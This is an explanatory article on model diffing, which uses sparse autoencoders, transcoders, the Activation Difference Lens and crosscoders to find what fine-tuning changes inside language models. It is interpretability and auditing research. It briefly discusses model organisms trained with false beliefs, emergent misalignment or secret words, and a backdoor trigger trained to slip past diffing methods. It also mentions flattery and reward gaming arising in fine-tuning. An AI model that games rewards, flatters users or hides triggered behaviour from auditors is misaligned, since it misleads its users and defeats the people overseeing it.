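# Model diffing with learned modules: approximating how fine-tuning changes a model's internal computation

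## Fine-tuning, activations and sparse dictionaries

Model diffing studies what further training has changed inside a neural network. It compares a language model before that training, called the base model, with the fine-tuned model that results. A developer might start from a model that only continues text and fine-tune it to answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or reason at length before answering. Ordinary testing compares how the two versions behave, whereas model diffing compares their internal computation, often using a small extra network, or module, whose parts a person can inspect one at a time. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

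### Inside a transformer layer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and then pass the vectors through a stack of layers, each made of two blocks.

The attention block carries information between positions. The update it adds at each token depends on that token's vector and those of the tokens before it. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix to get values for a large set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each value, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length.

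Neither block overwrites the vector; each computes an update and adds it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps of layer $l$ roughly as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)}), \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}).$$

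Each block in a transformer adds its output to a running sum, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. The vector at any depth therefore equals the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the blocks so far, and an investigator can ask how much each block contributed. A less convenient consequence is that if fine-tuning alters an early layer, every later layer receives a different input, and its output may shift even if its own weights have not changed.

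An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token. It depends on the input text, while the weights, which are the entries of the model's matrices, stay fixed once training ends.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, either on new examples or by rewarding some of its answers over others. An optimiser makes small changes to the model's weights, but the number and order of the layers usually stay the same, so layer 13 of the fine-tuned model corresponds to layer 13 of the base model. Model diffing relies heavily on this correspondence.

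### What weights and tests leave out

Anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, but the result is hard to interpret. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a pair of models that recurs in this field. DeepSeek made the second by fine-tuning the first on 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. Each model has about seven billion weights in 28 layers, so the subtraction yields billions of numbers. Hardly any of them means anything alone, because a weight matters only in combination with thousands of others.

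Testing behaviour avoids that problem, but it reveals only what the test's designer thought to look for. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) open *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* by asking whether OpenAI could have avoided releasing a model update that flattered its users absurdly, and whether inspecting the model's internals could have caught the flaw. They ask this as motivation and did not examine that model.

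*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes an "auditing game" that Olah and his interpretability team at OpenAI used to measure their progress. One researcher secretly modifies an image classifier, for instance so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Separate test sets of dogs and cats would miss this change because neither includes pictures with both animals. A second researcher then has to work out the modification using only interpretability tools, without looking at the classifier's mistakes. The aim was to develop a method that could find problems without having to "get lucky".

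### Why researchers stopped reading single neurons

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an investigator learns very little from knowing that it fired.

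The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by assigning each concept its own combination of neurons. The combinations overlap, but the interference is tolerable when only a few concepts are present at a time.

Bricken and colleagues also show that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and sees four equally common kinds of input, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts the next token perfectly for that kind and guesses among three tokens for the rest, at an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two kinds, the model guesses between two tokens for every input, at a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because its loss is lower.

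### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations and not to neurons, the task is to find those directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a module that rebuilds an activation from a few active features out of many. A feature here is one learned unit of the module, with a rule for when it is active and a direction, its decoder vector, that it writes when it is; many papers call it a "latent". Adapting the notation of Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE computes

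$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is the activation, $f(x)$ lists how strongly each feature fires, and $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which is how a feature stays off. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the decoder vectors. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1 .$$

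The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all the feature activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets.

A toy example illustrates the two terms. The activation is $x = (3, 4)$, and the dictionary has three features with decoder vectors $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The corresponding encoder rows are $(1, -1)$, $(-2, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and all biases are zero. The encoder produces $-1$, $-2$ and $5$, ReLU turns these into $0$, $0$ and $5$, and the decoder returns $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, a perfect copy from one active feature. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is 5. The first two features could also reconstruct the vector, with activations of 3 and 4, but the loss would be 7. Training with this penalty therefore favours the single feature that fits. If that feature represented legal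 language, for example, a person could describe the activation simply as "legal language".

In the same example, lowering the third feature's activation from 5 to 4.5 raises the squared error to 0.25 but reduces the penalty to 4.5. The total is 4.75, which is lower than the total for a perfect copy. An L1 penalty therefore makes features fire more weakly than they should. This bias, known as shrinkage, causes real trouble when an SAE has to cover two models.

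Researchers want to keep L0 low, where L0 is the number of features active at once, averaged over tokens. In the toy case, L0 is 1 for the first solution and 2 for the second. But a count changes in whole steps, so it gives the optimiser no useful gradient, and training penalises L1 instead. Besides shrinkage, the L1 penalty has another problem. Bussmann and colleagues note that doubling every decoder vector and halving every activation halves the penalty without changing the output. SAE designers prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder vector at one.

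BatchTopK uses no sparsity penalty. The researcher chooses an average number $k$ of active features per token, and during training the module keeps only the $n \times k$ strongest activations in a batch of $n$ tokens and zeroes the rest. With three tokens and $k = 2$, it keeps six activations, and the three tokens might have one, two and three of them. When the SAE later runs on single tokens, it has no batch to rank against, so it keeps activations above a fixed threshold, estimated from the weakest activations kept in earlier batches. On the small models GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than forcing exactly $k$ features on every token. One of their SAEs used a single feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

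Dictionaries of this kind have many more features than the activations they describe have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features and judged the typical feature interpretable, but this doesn't show that the network computes with those features. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. An interpretable feature may be something the model uses, but testing this requires intervening on the model.

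### Transcoders, which imitate a computation

An SAE describes a state. It can report that a feature for Polish surnames is active after a certain MLP, but it holds no account of how the MLP arrived there. A transcoder is a sparse module that receives the MLP's input and predicts its output. Dunefsky and colleagues define it by

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

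with the training loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}}(x) = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\,\|z(x)\|_1 .$$

The module has the same equations as an SAE, except that its target is $\text{MLP}(x)$ instead of $x$. Each feature therefore pairs a condition on the block's input (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) with a contribution to the block's output (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), and together these form a small piece of computation.

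Transcoders make it possible to read some connections between features from the weights. When a feature in one layer's transcoder acts directly on a feature in a later layer's transcoder at the same token, the size of the effect is the first feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder vector with the second feature's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every input. With SAEs, the corresponding path runs through the MLP's neurons, and its strength varies with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues used the same method on the first layer of GPT-2 Small to find which vocabulary entries would most activate one particular feature, without looking at any sentences. The top entries were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames and mostly Polish by their reading.

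Transcoder features seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on one layer of Pythia-410M, the same researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE. Accuracy is more disputed. They found transcoders at least as faithful as SAEs on three small models, but Shi and colleagues cite results from Google's Gemma Scope project in which transcoders did strictly worse across six layers of Gemma 2 2B. Whether transcoders improve on neurons at all is again an open question, because Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match single neurons.

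Squared error on vectors is in any case an imperfect guide, since a large component of an activation may have little effect on what the model outputs. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that spent 593 features on a cluster around one high-variance direction, although scrambling that direction on every token after the first barely changed the output. Researchers therefore also compare the next-token probabilities directly, using the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence:

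$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P(i)\,\ln\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)} .$$

$P$ is the reference distribution, for instance the fine-tuned model's, and $Q$ is the distribution being tested. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as $Q$ gives lower probability to tokens that are likely under $P$. If $P$ gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and $Q$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives about 0.37, so the order matters.

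### Where "model diffing" comes from

Programmers usually review a new version of a program by reading the "diff", a listing of the lines that changed, rather than the whole program. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI safety in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a research note from the AI company Anthropic. They suggest that one might review a model by studying how it has changed from a model already in use, and they trace the problem to co-author Olah's team at OpenAI in 2018. Hubinger's post gives an early public definition of model diffing as a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, and suggests using it to follow a model through training. The Anthropic note popularized the term and introduced many readers to the crosscoder, a model-diffing tool that fits one dictionary to both models. The term has since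 narrowed, and by 2026 the LessWrong forum's reference page *Model Diffing* recorded a specific use for the internal changes that fine-tuning introduces.

Researchers hope that a change will be easier to understand than a whole model. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining, the long first phase on vast amounts of text, gives a model its general knowledge and general-purpose machinery. Fine-tuning typically uses far less computation, so they expect it to change the model only in limited ways. Lindsey and colleagues add some evidence. Several studies had found that fine-tuned models relied on much the same mechanisms as their base models, and SAEs trained on a base model largely carried over to its fine-tuned versions. On this view, the limited change is also the part that matters most for safety,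 because habits such as flattery or gaming a reward often take hold during fine-tuning. Dumas and colleagues concede that base models probably show such behaviour as well, and that fine-tuning may mainly alter how often it appears and what triggers it.

Fine-tuning may be hard to interpret even when it uses much less compute than pretraining. A short run could slightly shift thousands of features, and those shifts together may be no easier to understand than the original model. Fine-tuning also may not stay small relative to pretraining, since developers decide how much to do. Minder and colleagues themselves wrote in 2025 that conclusive evidence for fine-tuning mostly repurposing existing abilities "remains elusive".

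The best later support comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained transcoder adapters, modules that run beside the base model's MLPs and add only what fine-tuning changed in them. Their adapters needed an L0 (the average number of active features per token) of 0.1 to 10 in each layer, while modules that reconstruct a model's activations or computation in full typically need 20 to 200. Across 28 layers, that is still about 3 to 280 active features per token. The adapters also rely on the base MLPs, which nobody has explained.

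## Locating change by subtracting and swapping activations

Because the layers of the two models correspond, researchers can run the same text through both and compare them layer by layer without training anything new. Subtracting one model's activation from the other's shows where they differ and in which direction. Replacing an activation in one model with the corresponding activation from the other shows how much that difference affects the output.

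### Subtracting on matched inputs

At layer $\ell$ and token $j$, the difference is

$$\delta_{\ell,j} = h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,j}.$$

Both activations have to come from the same tokens. If each model wrote its own answer, the models would soon be processing different text, and the subtraction would mostly measure the difference in text. To study answers, researchers can let one model write them and feed the finished text to both.

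A single difference is about as hard to interpret as a single activation, and much of it depends on the particular text. Averaging over many texts removes the part that varies. Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the difference was $(0.9, 0.3)$ on one text and $(1.1, -0.3)$ on another. The second component cancels in the average, $(1, 0)$, leaving the constant shift that the fine-tuned model adds regardless of the text. But averaging also hides changes confined to a few contexts. If fine-tuning shifts the activations on only one text in 10,000, the average contains a ten-thousandth of that shift.

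### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, a method based on this constant push. The method is meant for an investigator who has both models but has never seen the fine-tuning data and does not know what the fine-tuning was for.

The method starts from 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, the researchers subtract the activations at each of the first five tokens and average over the samples, separately for each position:

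$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \delta_j(x_n), \qquad N = 10{,}000, \quad j = 0, \dots, 4.$$

They then turn these five vectors into words with two existing tools. The logit lens applies the step that normally converts the last layer's activation into next-token scores directly to $\bar\delta_j$, skipping the remaining layers. Patchscope uses those layers by giving the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats words in a pattern ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends in a question mark, then replacing the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model tends to continue with a word for what the inserted vector represents. Because the example words can also appear among the resulting tokens, the researchers run three such prompts with different words and keep only tokens that rank highly under all three. They also try 30 scales and have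 a language model pick the one that gives the most coherent set of tokens.

The same vectors can steer the model. The researchers add $\bar\delta_j$ at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 everyday requests, scaling the vector as much as they can while keeping the text coherent. One of their models was trained on sequences of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. When this model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote "a cozy cat coffee".

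In the last step, an agent based on GPT-5 receives the top 20 tokens from both tools at each position, together with one steered and one unsteered answer to each request. It forms a hypothesis about the fine-tuning, and in some runs it is allowed to test this by sending a few prompts to both models. A second language model, which has access to the correct answer, grades the agent's final description from 1 to 5.

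### How well the agent did

Grading requires model organisms, which are models deliberately fine-tuned to have a known trait. Minder, Slocum and colleagues used 33 of them, built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a false claim from synthetic documents, such as that Kansas voters accepted an abortion ban that they in fact rejected. Six were trained on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice, which also made them misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Another six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word, and the last was the model that preferred cats.

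At the best position for each model, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. Far fewer were relevant when the researchers read the fine-tuned model's average activation without subtracting the base model's, so the subtraction adds information.

The main comparison for the agents was with "blackbox" agents, which could talk to both models and saw ordinary answers to the same 20 requests but had no results from the lens.

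| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% of organisms | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Blackbox | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 requires little more than the general subject, such as baking. Higher grades require details, such as the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. The lens is therefore much better at revealing the general subject of the fine-tuning than the specific details it taught. The paper's headline figure, that the lens makes an agent over 30 times better at specific details, depends on the 1% in the last row, and one or two more successes would change it a lot. The blackbox agents also did very well on the guessing-game models, whose replies disclose the game to anyone who talks to them.

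Much of this procedure consists of language models judging language models. Different graders disagreed noticeably about how many tokens were relevant, but all of them found many more in the activation differences than in either model's activations alone. Interpreting these traces apparently doesn't require a strong agent either. In a single run with the weaker GPT-5 Chat in place of GPT-5, the agent with the lens and five prompts still identified the general subject for 97% of organisms, while the blackbox agent with 50 prompts identified it for 12%.

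### Why the traces are so easy to read

A model trained on false baking advice carries a baking signal even while it processes unrelated web text. Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every document in the fine-tuning set is about the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time, and nothing in the training penalises it for doing so on other text.

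They tested this by replacing one direction of the activation and leaving the rest alone:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{\top}}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}.$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. If $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, the base activation is $(1, 5)$ and the fine-tuned one is $(3, 4)$, then $\tilde h$ is $(1, 4)$. On the fine-tuning documents, this replacement worsened the predictions of all three models tested. On ordinary text, it improved the predictions of a Qwen and a Llama model, as the overfitting explanation implies. The third model, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but it also got worse when the researchers replaced the parts along unrelated directions for comparison. They attribute this to its activations having drifted so far from the base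 model's that inserting almost anything from the base model caused some damage, a problem that can affect any swapping experiment.

If training on uniform documents causes the trace, mixing in other text should weaken it. The researchers kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Even one sample for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with twice as much web text, steering had almost no more effect than the baseline. The false beliefs also weakened, clearly in Llama 3.2 1B and much less in the other two models. So a trait can largely survive while most of the evidence the lens relies on disappears. The researchers also retrained models with emergent misalignment, mixing in ordinary chat data. The misalignment persisted and the trace shrank, but the agent with the lens still outscored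 the blackbox agent with 50 prompts.

Ordinary fine-tuning is far more varied than the training of these organisms. When the researchers compared three base models with their chat versions, they found no clear trace of the fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than the tests on organisms, because the training data was unknown and they had to use a public chat dataset to judge relevance. Three vision-language models adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images showed a faint trace. Narrow training was still detectable when combined with chat training. The researchers subtracted a raw base model's activations from those of an organism built on its chat version, so that the difference reflected both kinds of training, and the agent did about as well as before. They warn that such organisms are poor stand-ins for realistic fine-tuning, and a diffing method that works on them may succeed because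 of how they were made.

Later work found limits to the lens even on model organisms. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the two models' next-token scores instead of their activations, and found more relevant tokens than the lens at every mixing ratio. They attribute this to the lens needing a very prominent signal, whereas comparing scores can also pick up small shifts among tokens the model is unlikely to produce. Both methods may miss a hidden behaviour. When Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained models with a secret trigger to match the base model on text without the trigger, the words that would have revealed the behaviour fell far down both methods' rankings.

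### Swapping activations and measuring the gap

The size of an activation difference is a poor guide to its effect on the output. To measure that effect, Minder and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version. They took 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model and ran them through the base model as far as layer 13, the middle layer. They then put the resulting activations into the chat model and let its remaining layers finish the computation. Writing $h_a$ for whatever activation they insert, the loss is

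$$D(h_a) = \text{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{chat}}_{h^{\text{chat}} \leftarrow h_a} \,\middle\|\, p^{\text{chat}}\right).$$

The first distribution is the chat model's prediction after the swap, and the second is its normal prediction. Inserting the unmodified base activation gives the full gap, $D(h_{\text{base}})$. Any method that claims to describe the difference between the models can then add its description to the base activation and see how far the gap closes:

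$$\text{share of the KL gap recovered} = 1 - \frac{D(h_a)}{D(h_{\text{base}})}.$$

If the full gap is 1.0 and a method leaves 0.4, it has recovered 60% of the gap. Dumas and colleagues report that share for a crosscoder on this pair of models. They report a higher share for a diff-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on the activation differences.

A high share is limited evidence that a method captures what fine-tuning changed. The layers above the swap belong to the chat model in every run, so the gap doesn't include the effects of changes to those layers. A method could recover 100% of the gap at layer 13 and still describe none of the changes in the second half of the network. Part of the gap may also come from the mismatch seen with Gemma 3 1B, since the upper layers receive activations unlike those they were trained on.

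The gap is concentrated at the start of an answer. Minder and colleagues found that the KL divergence was more than three times larger over tokens 2 to 10 than over whole responses (they skipped the first token). This is plausible because the opening words determine whether the model will comply, refuse or ask for clarification. After those words, even a base model can infer much of how the answer should continue. An average over long responses therefore gives most of its weight to tokens on which the two models hardly differ.

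Chat models also rely on template tokens, which mark where each message begins and ends and who is speaking. In another version of the experiment, the researchers inserted base activations everywhere except at these tokens, where they kept the chat model's own. This left a KL divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the first nine tokens. It worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of a set of crosscoder features, which had closed about 50% of the gap in the first nine tokens. Including the first response token would have made the result look better than it was, because the model predicts that token directly from a template token, where its activation is already correct, so the divergence there is almost zero.

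Restoring a handful of positions thus recovers a good part of the chat model's behaviour, but the behaviour need not originate at those positions. By layer 13, many attention layers could have carried information from the user's message to the markers that follow it. The restored activations may therefore contain the chat model's summary of the whole request, produced by changes at other positions and in earlier layers.

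Results on the secret-word models also point to such markers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a module that translates activations into written descriptions. For most guessing-game organisms, the module's description of the activation difference from the original model named the secret word. The word was often readable at tokens that refer to the model itself, such as the assistant tag. Activations at these tokens were identical for every prompt, so an investigator could often recover the word without designing a special question or letting the model answer.

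### Swapping whole layers

Researchers can also swap the weights themselves, which is called model stitching. Dumas and colleagues progressively replaced the layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B with the corresponding layers of the chat version. With half of the layers replaced, the model began to follow instructions but kept the base model's blunter manner.

The model's answers about its own origin changed later in the replacement. When asked who had trained it, the model answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI" at early stages. It identified itself as Gemma, trained by Google, only once the replacement had passed somewhere between layers 20 and 25 of its 26 layers. The researchers suggest that the replaced layers already represented that the model was a chatbot, and that the remaining base layers turned this into the name most strongly associated with chatbots in their training data. On this reading,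 the late layers hold the model's specific identity.

The observation comes from a footnote and concerns a single model. Another possible explanation is that the chat model represents "Gemma" in earlier layers, but in a form that the base model's late layers cannot turn into the right words. The name would then appear only when the chat model's late layers were in place. Stitching shows which layers are needed for a behaviour when the others are held fixed, and these may not be the layers where the relevant information first arises.

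### Why a located difference is not yet a changed computation

Similarly, a difference found by subtracting activations may not originate at the layer where it appears. A difference at layer 13 may come from that layer's changed weights or from a change to its input that began as early as layer 2.

For a single block, adding and subtracting one term separates the two cases. Let $f_{\text{base}}$ and $f_{\text{tuned}}$ be the functions that the block computes in the two models, and $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{tuned}}$ the inputs it receives. Then

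$$f_{\text{tuned}}(h_{\text{tuned}}) - f_{\text{base}}(h_{\text{base}}) = \underbrace{f_{\text{tuned}}(h_{\text{tuned}}) - f_{\text{base}}(h_{\text{tuned}})}_{\text{changed computation}} + \underbrace{f_{\text{base}}(h_{\text{tuned}}) - f_{\text{base}}(h_{\text{base}})}_{\text{inherited change}}.$$

The changed computation is the difference between the two blocks' outputs on the same input. The inherited change is the part of the total output difference between the models that the base block would also produce, because its input from earlier layers has changed.

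Suppose the block's input and output are single numbers, with $f_{\text{base}}(h) = 2h$ and $f_{\text{tuned}}(h) = 2.5h$. The block receives 1 in the base model and 1.2 in the fine-tuned model, so the outputs are 2.0 and 3.0, a difference of 1.0. On the input 1.2, the base block would output 2.4. The changed computation therefore accounts for 3.0 − 2.4 = 0.6 of the difference, and the remaining 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 is inherited from the changed input.

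The two parts can also cancel. If fine-tuning had instead reduced the block's multiplier from 2 to $5/3$, the fine-tuned block would turn 1.2 into 2.0, exactly the base model's output. Subtracting the outputs would give zero, hiding both the changed computation of $-0.4$ and the inherited change of $+0.4$.

The split depends on which model's input is used to compare the blocks. In the first example, using the base model's input of 1 would give 0.5 for the changed computation and leave 0.5 as inherited. Using the fine-tuned model's input makes sense when the aim is to explain the fine-tuned model, because its blocks receive those inputs. With both models available, the changed computation can then be calculated exactly by running the base block on the fine-tuned model's input and subtracting its output from the fine-tuned block's output. This gives a long list of numbers for every token, so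 Hu and colleagues train transcoder adapters to approximate it with a few readable features.

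## Crosscoders: one dictionary for both models

Averaging activation differences gives one direction per position, which is enough to reveal the subject of narrow fine-tuning, but chat training changes many things at once and leaves no clear average. A crosscoder breaks such a change into readable parts by fitting a single dictionary of features to both models. If a researcher instead trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each model, randomness in training would produce two dictionaries whose features would have to be matched before they could be compared.

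### One activation, two decoder vectors

Lindsey and colleagues introduced crosscoders partly to follow features through the layers of a single model, where a concept often persists from layer to layer while its direction slowly drifts. The same module can compare two models. The researcher runs one text through both, takes the activation at the same layer and token in each, and gives the pair to the crosscoder, which computes

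$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\!\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{tuned}} \cdot h^{\text{tuned}} + b_j\right),$$

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{tuned}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{tuned}} + b^{\text{tuned}}.$$

Feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$, computed from both models' activations together. It also has two decoder vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{tuned}}$, one for reconstructing each model's activation. The feature is therefore active for both models at once, but it can contribute a different vector to each reconstruction.

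Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has two features. The first feature has the vector $(1, 0)$ in both models. The second has $(0, 0)$ in the base model and $(0, 1)$ in the fine-tuned model. If they fire with strengths 3 and 2, the crosscoder reconstructs the base activation as $(3, 0)$ and the fine-tuned activation as $(3, 2)$. The second feature accounts for the entire difference, and a researcher can try to interpret it by looking at the texts on which it fires.

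In the original version, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\|_2^2 + \|h^{\text{tuned}} - \hat h^{\text{tuned}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2 + \|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|_2\right).$$

A crosscoder cannot fix its decoder vectors at length one, as an ordinary SAE can, because their lengths show how much each model uses a feature. The sparsity penalty therefore multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of its two decoder vectors' lengths, so the crosscoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

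The penalty could instead use the length of the single vector made by joining the two decoder vectors, $\sqrt{\|d^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|d^{\text{tuned}}\|^2}$. This would treat the crosscoder as an ordinary SAE trained on joined activations. Suppose a feature's fine-tuned vector has length 1 and its base vector has length 0.1. Removing the base vector lowers the sum from 1.1 to 1, but lowers the joined length only from about 1.005 to 1. The joined version therefore puts little pressure on small leftover vectors, while the sum penalizes all length at the same rate and pushes them to zero. Lindsey and colleagues noted that the joined version gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features, but used the sum. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up note from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025), reports that the joined version produces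 no features exclusive to one model.

### Sorting features by the length of their vectors

Once the crosscoder is trained, the comparison needs only its decoder vectors. Minder and colleagues express the relative length of a feature's two vectors as

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|_2 - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\!\left(\|d_j^{\text{tuned}}\|_2,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|_2\right)}\right).$$

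The value is 1 if the base vector has zero length, 0 if the fine-tuned vector does, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if its value is at least 0.9 (the fine-tuned models they study are chat models), "base-only" if it is at most 0.1, and "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. A chat-only feature can therefore have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector, and the shorter vector of a shared feature is at least four-fifths as long as the longer one.

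*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) uses a simpler ratio, one vector's length divided by the sum of both lengths. For lengths of 1 and 0.2, this ratio is 0.83 and $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ is 0.9, so cut-offs from one paper cannot be reused directly in the other.

Both measures ignore direction, so a feature counts as shared if its vectors in the two models are equally long, even if they point in quite different directions.

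### What the first crosscoders found

Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 chat model from Anthropic, and its base model. They trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer and found that the relative lengths fell into three clear clusters. Nearly all the features were shared, but each model also had between four and five thousand of its own, which the researchers interpreted as concepts that fine-tuning had added or removed.

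Some of these made sense. Several base-specific features represented the kinds of human-assistant conversations that Claude is trained not to have, and one fired on dialogues with a smartphone assistant. The researchers said that they had cherry-picked the examples and that most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret on first inspection. They asked readers to treat the note like results shown at a lab meeting.

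Almost all the shared features had closely aligned vectors in the two models, which suggests that they represent the same concept in both. For a few thousand, the correlation between the two vectors was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way, but did not investigate further. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found that these misaligned features often fire only in specific contexts or on a single token.

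Nobody outside Anthropic could inspect that crosscoder. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (Kissane et al., 2024) describes a smaller one, with published weights, trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It had 16,384 features, of which 81 were active on an average token, and it explained about 77% of the variance in each model's activations. The features again formed three clusters, and the shared features again had mostly aligned vectors. About 225 features were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. One of the chat-specific features seemed to fire at the end of an instruction, just before the assistant replies. The shared features were easier to interpret but more mundane. For example, one was for the end of an acronym in brackets.

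The imbalance between 225 and 60 is unexpected given Anthropic's results, where the two models consistently had almost equal numbers of exclusive features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to reproduce this symmetry with synthetic data in which they knew the true number of exclusive concepts, but the crosscoder's counts followed the true proportions. They concluded that the symmetry probably came from their particular models or training set-up. Replicating the three clusters shows only that crosscoders of this design reliably produce them, because the penalty on summed lengths would encourage such clusters even if many of the concepts existed in both models.

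### Complete Shrinkage

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can give a feature a base vector of length zero even though the base model represents the concept. They call one Complete Shrinkage.

Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, but the base model represents it more weakly. When the feature fires with activation $f$, the concept adds a vector of length $fc$ to the base activation, where $c$ is its true strength in the base model. Training has to choose a length $b$ for the base decoder vector. If $f$ is held fixed and no other feature covers this direction, the part of the loss that depends on $b$ is

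$$(fc - fb)^2 + \lambda f b.$$

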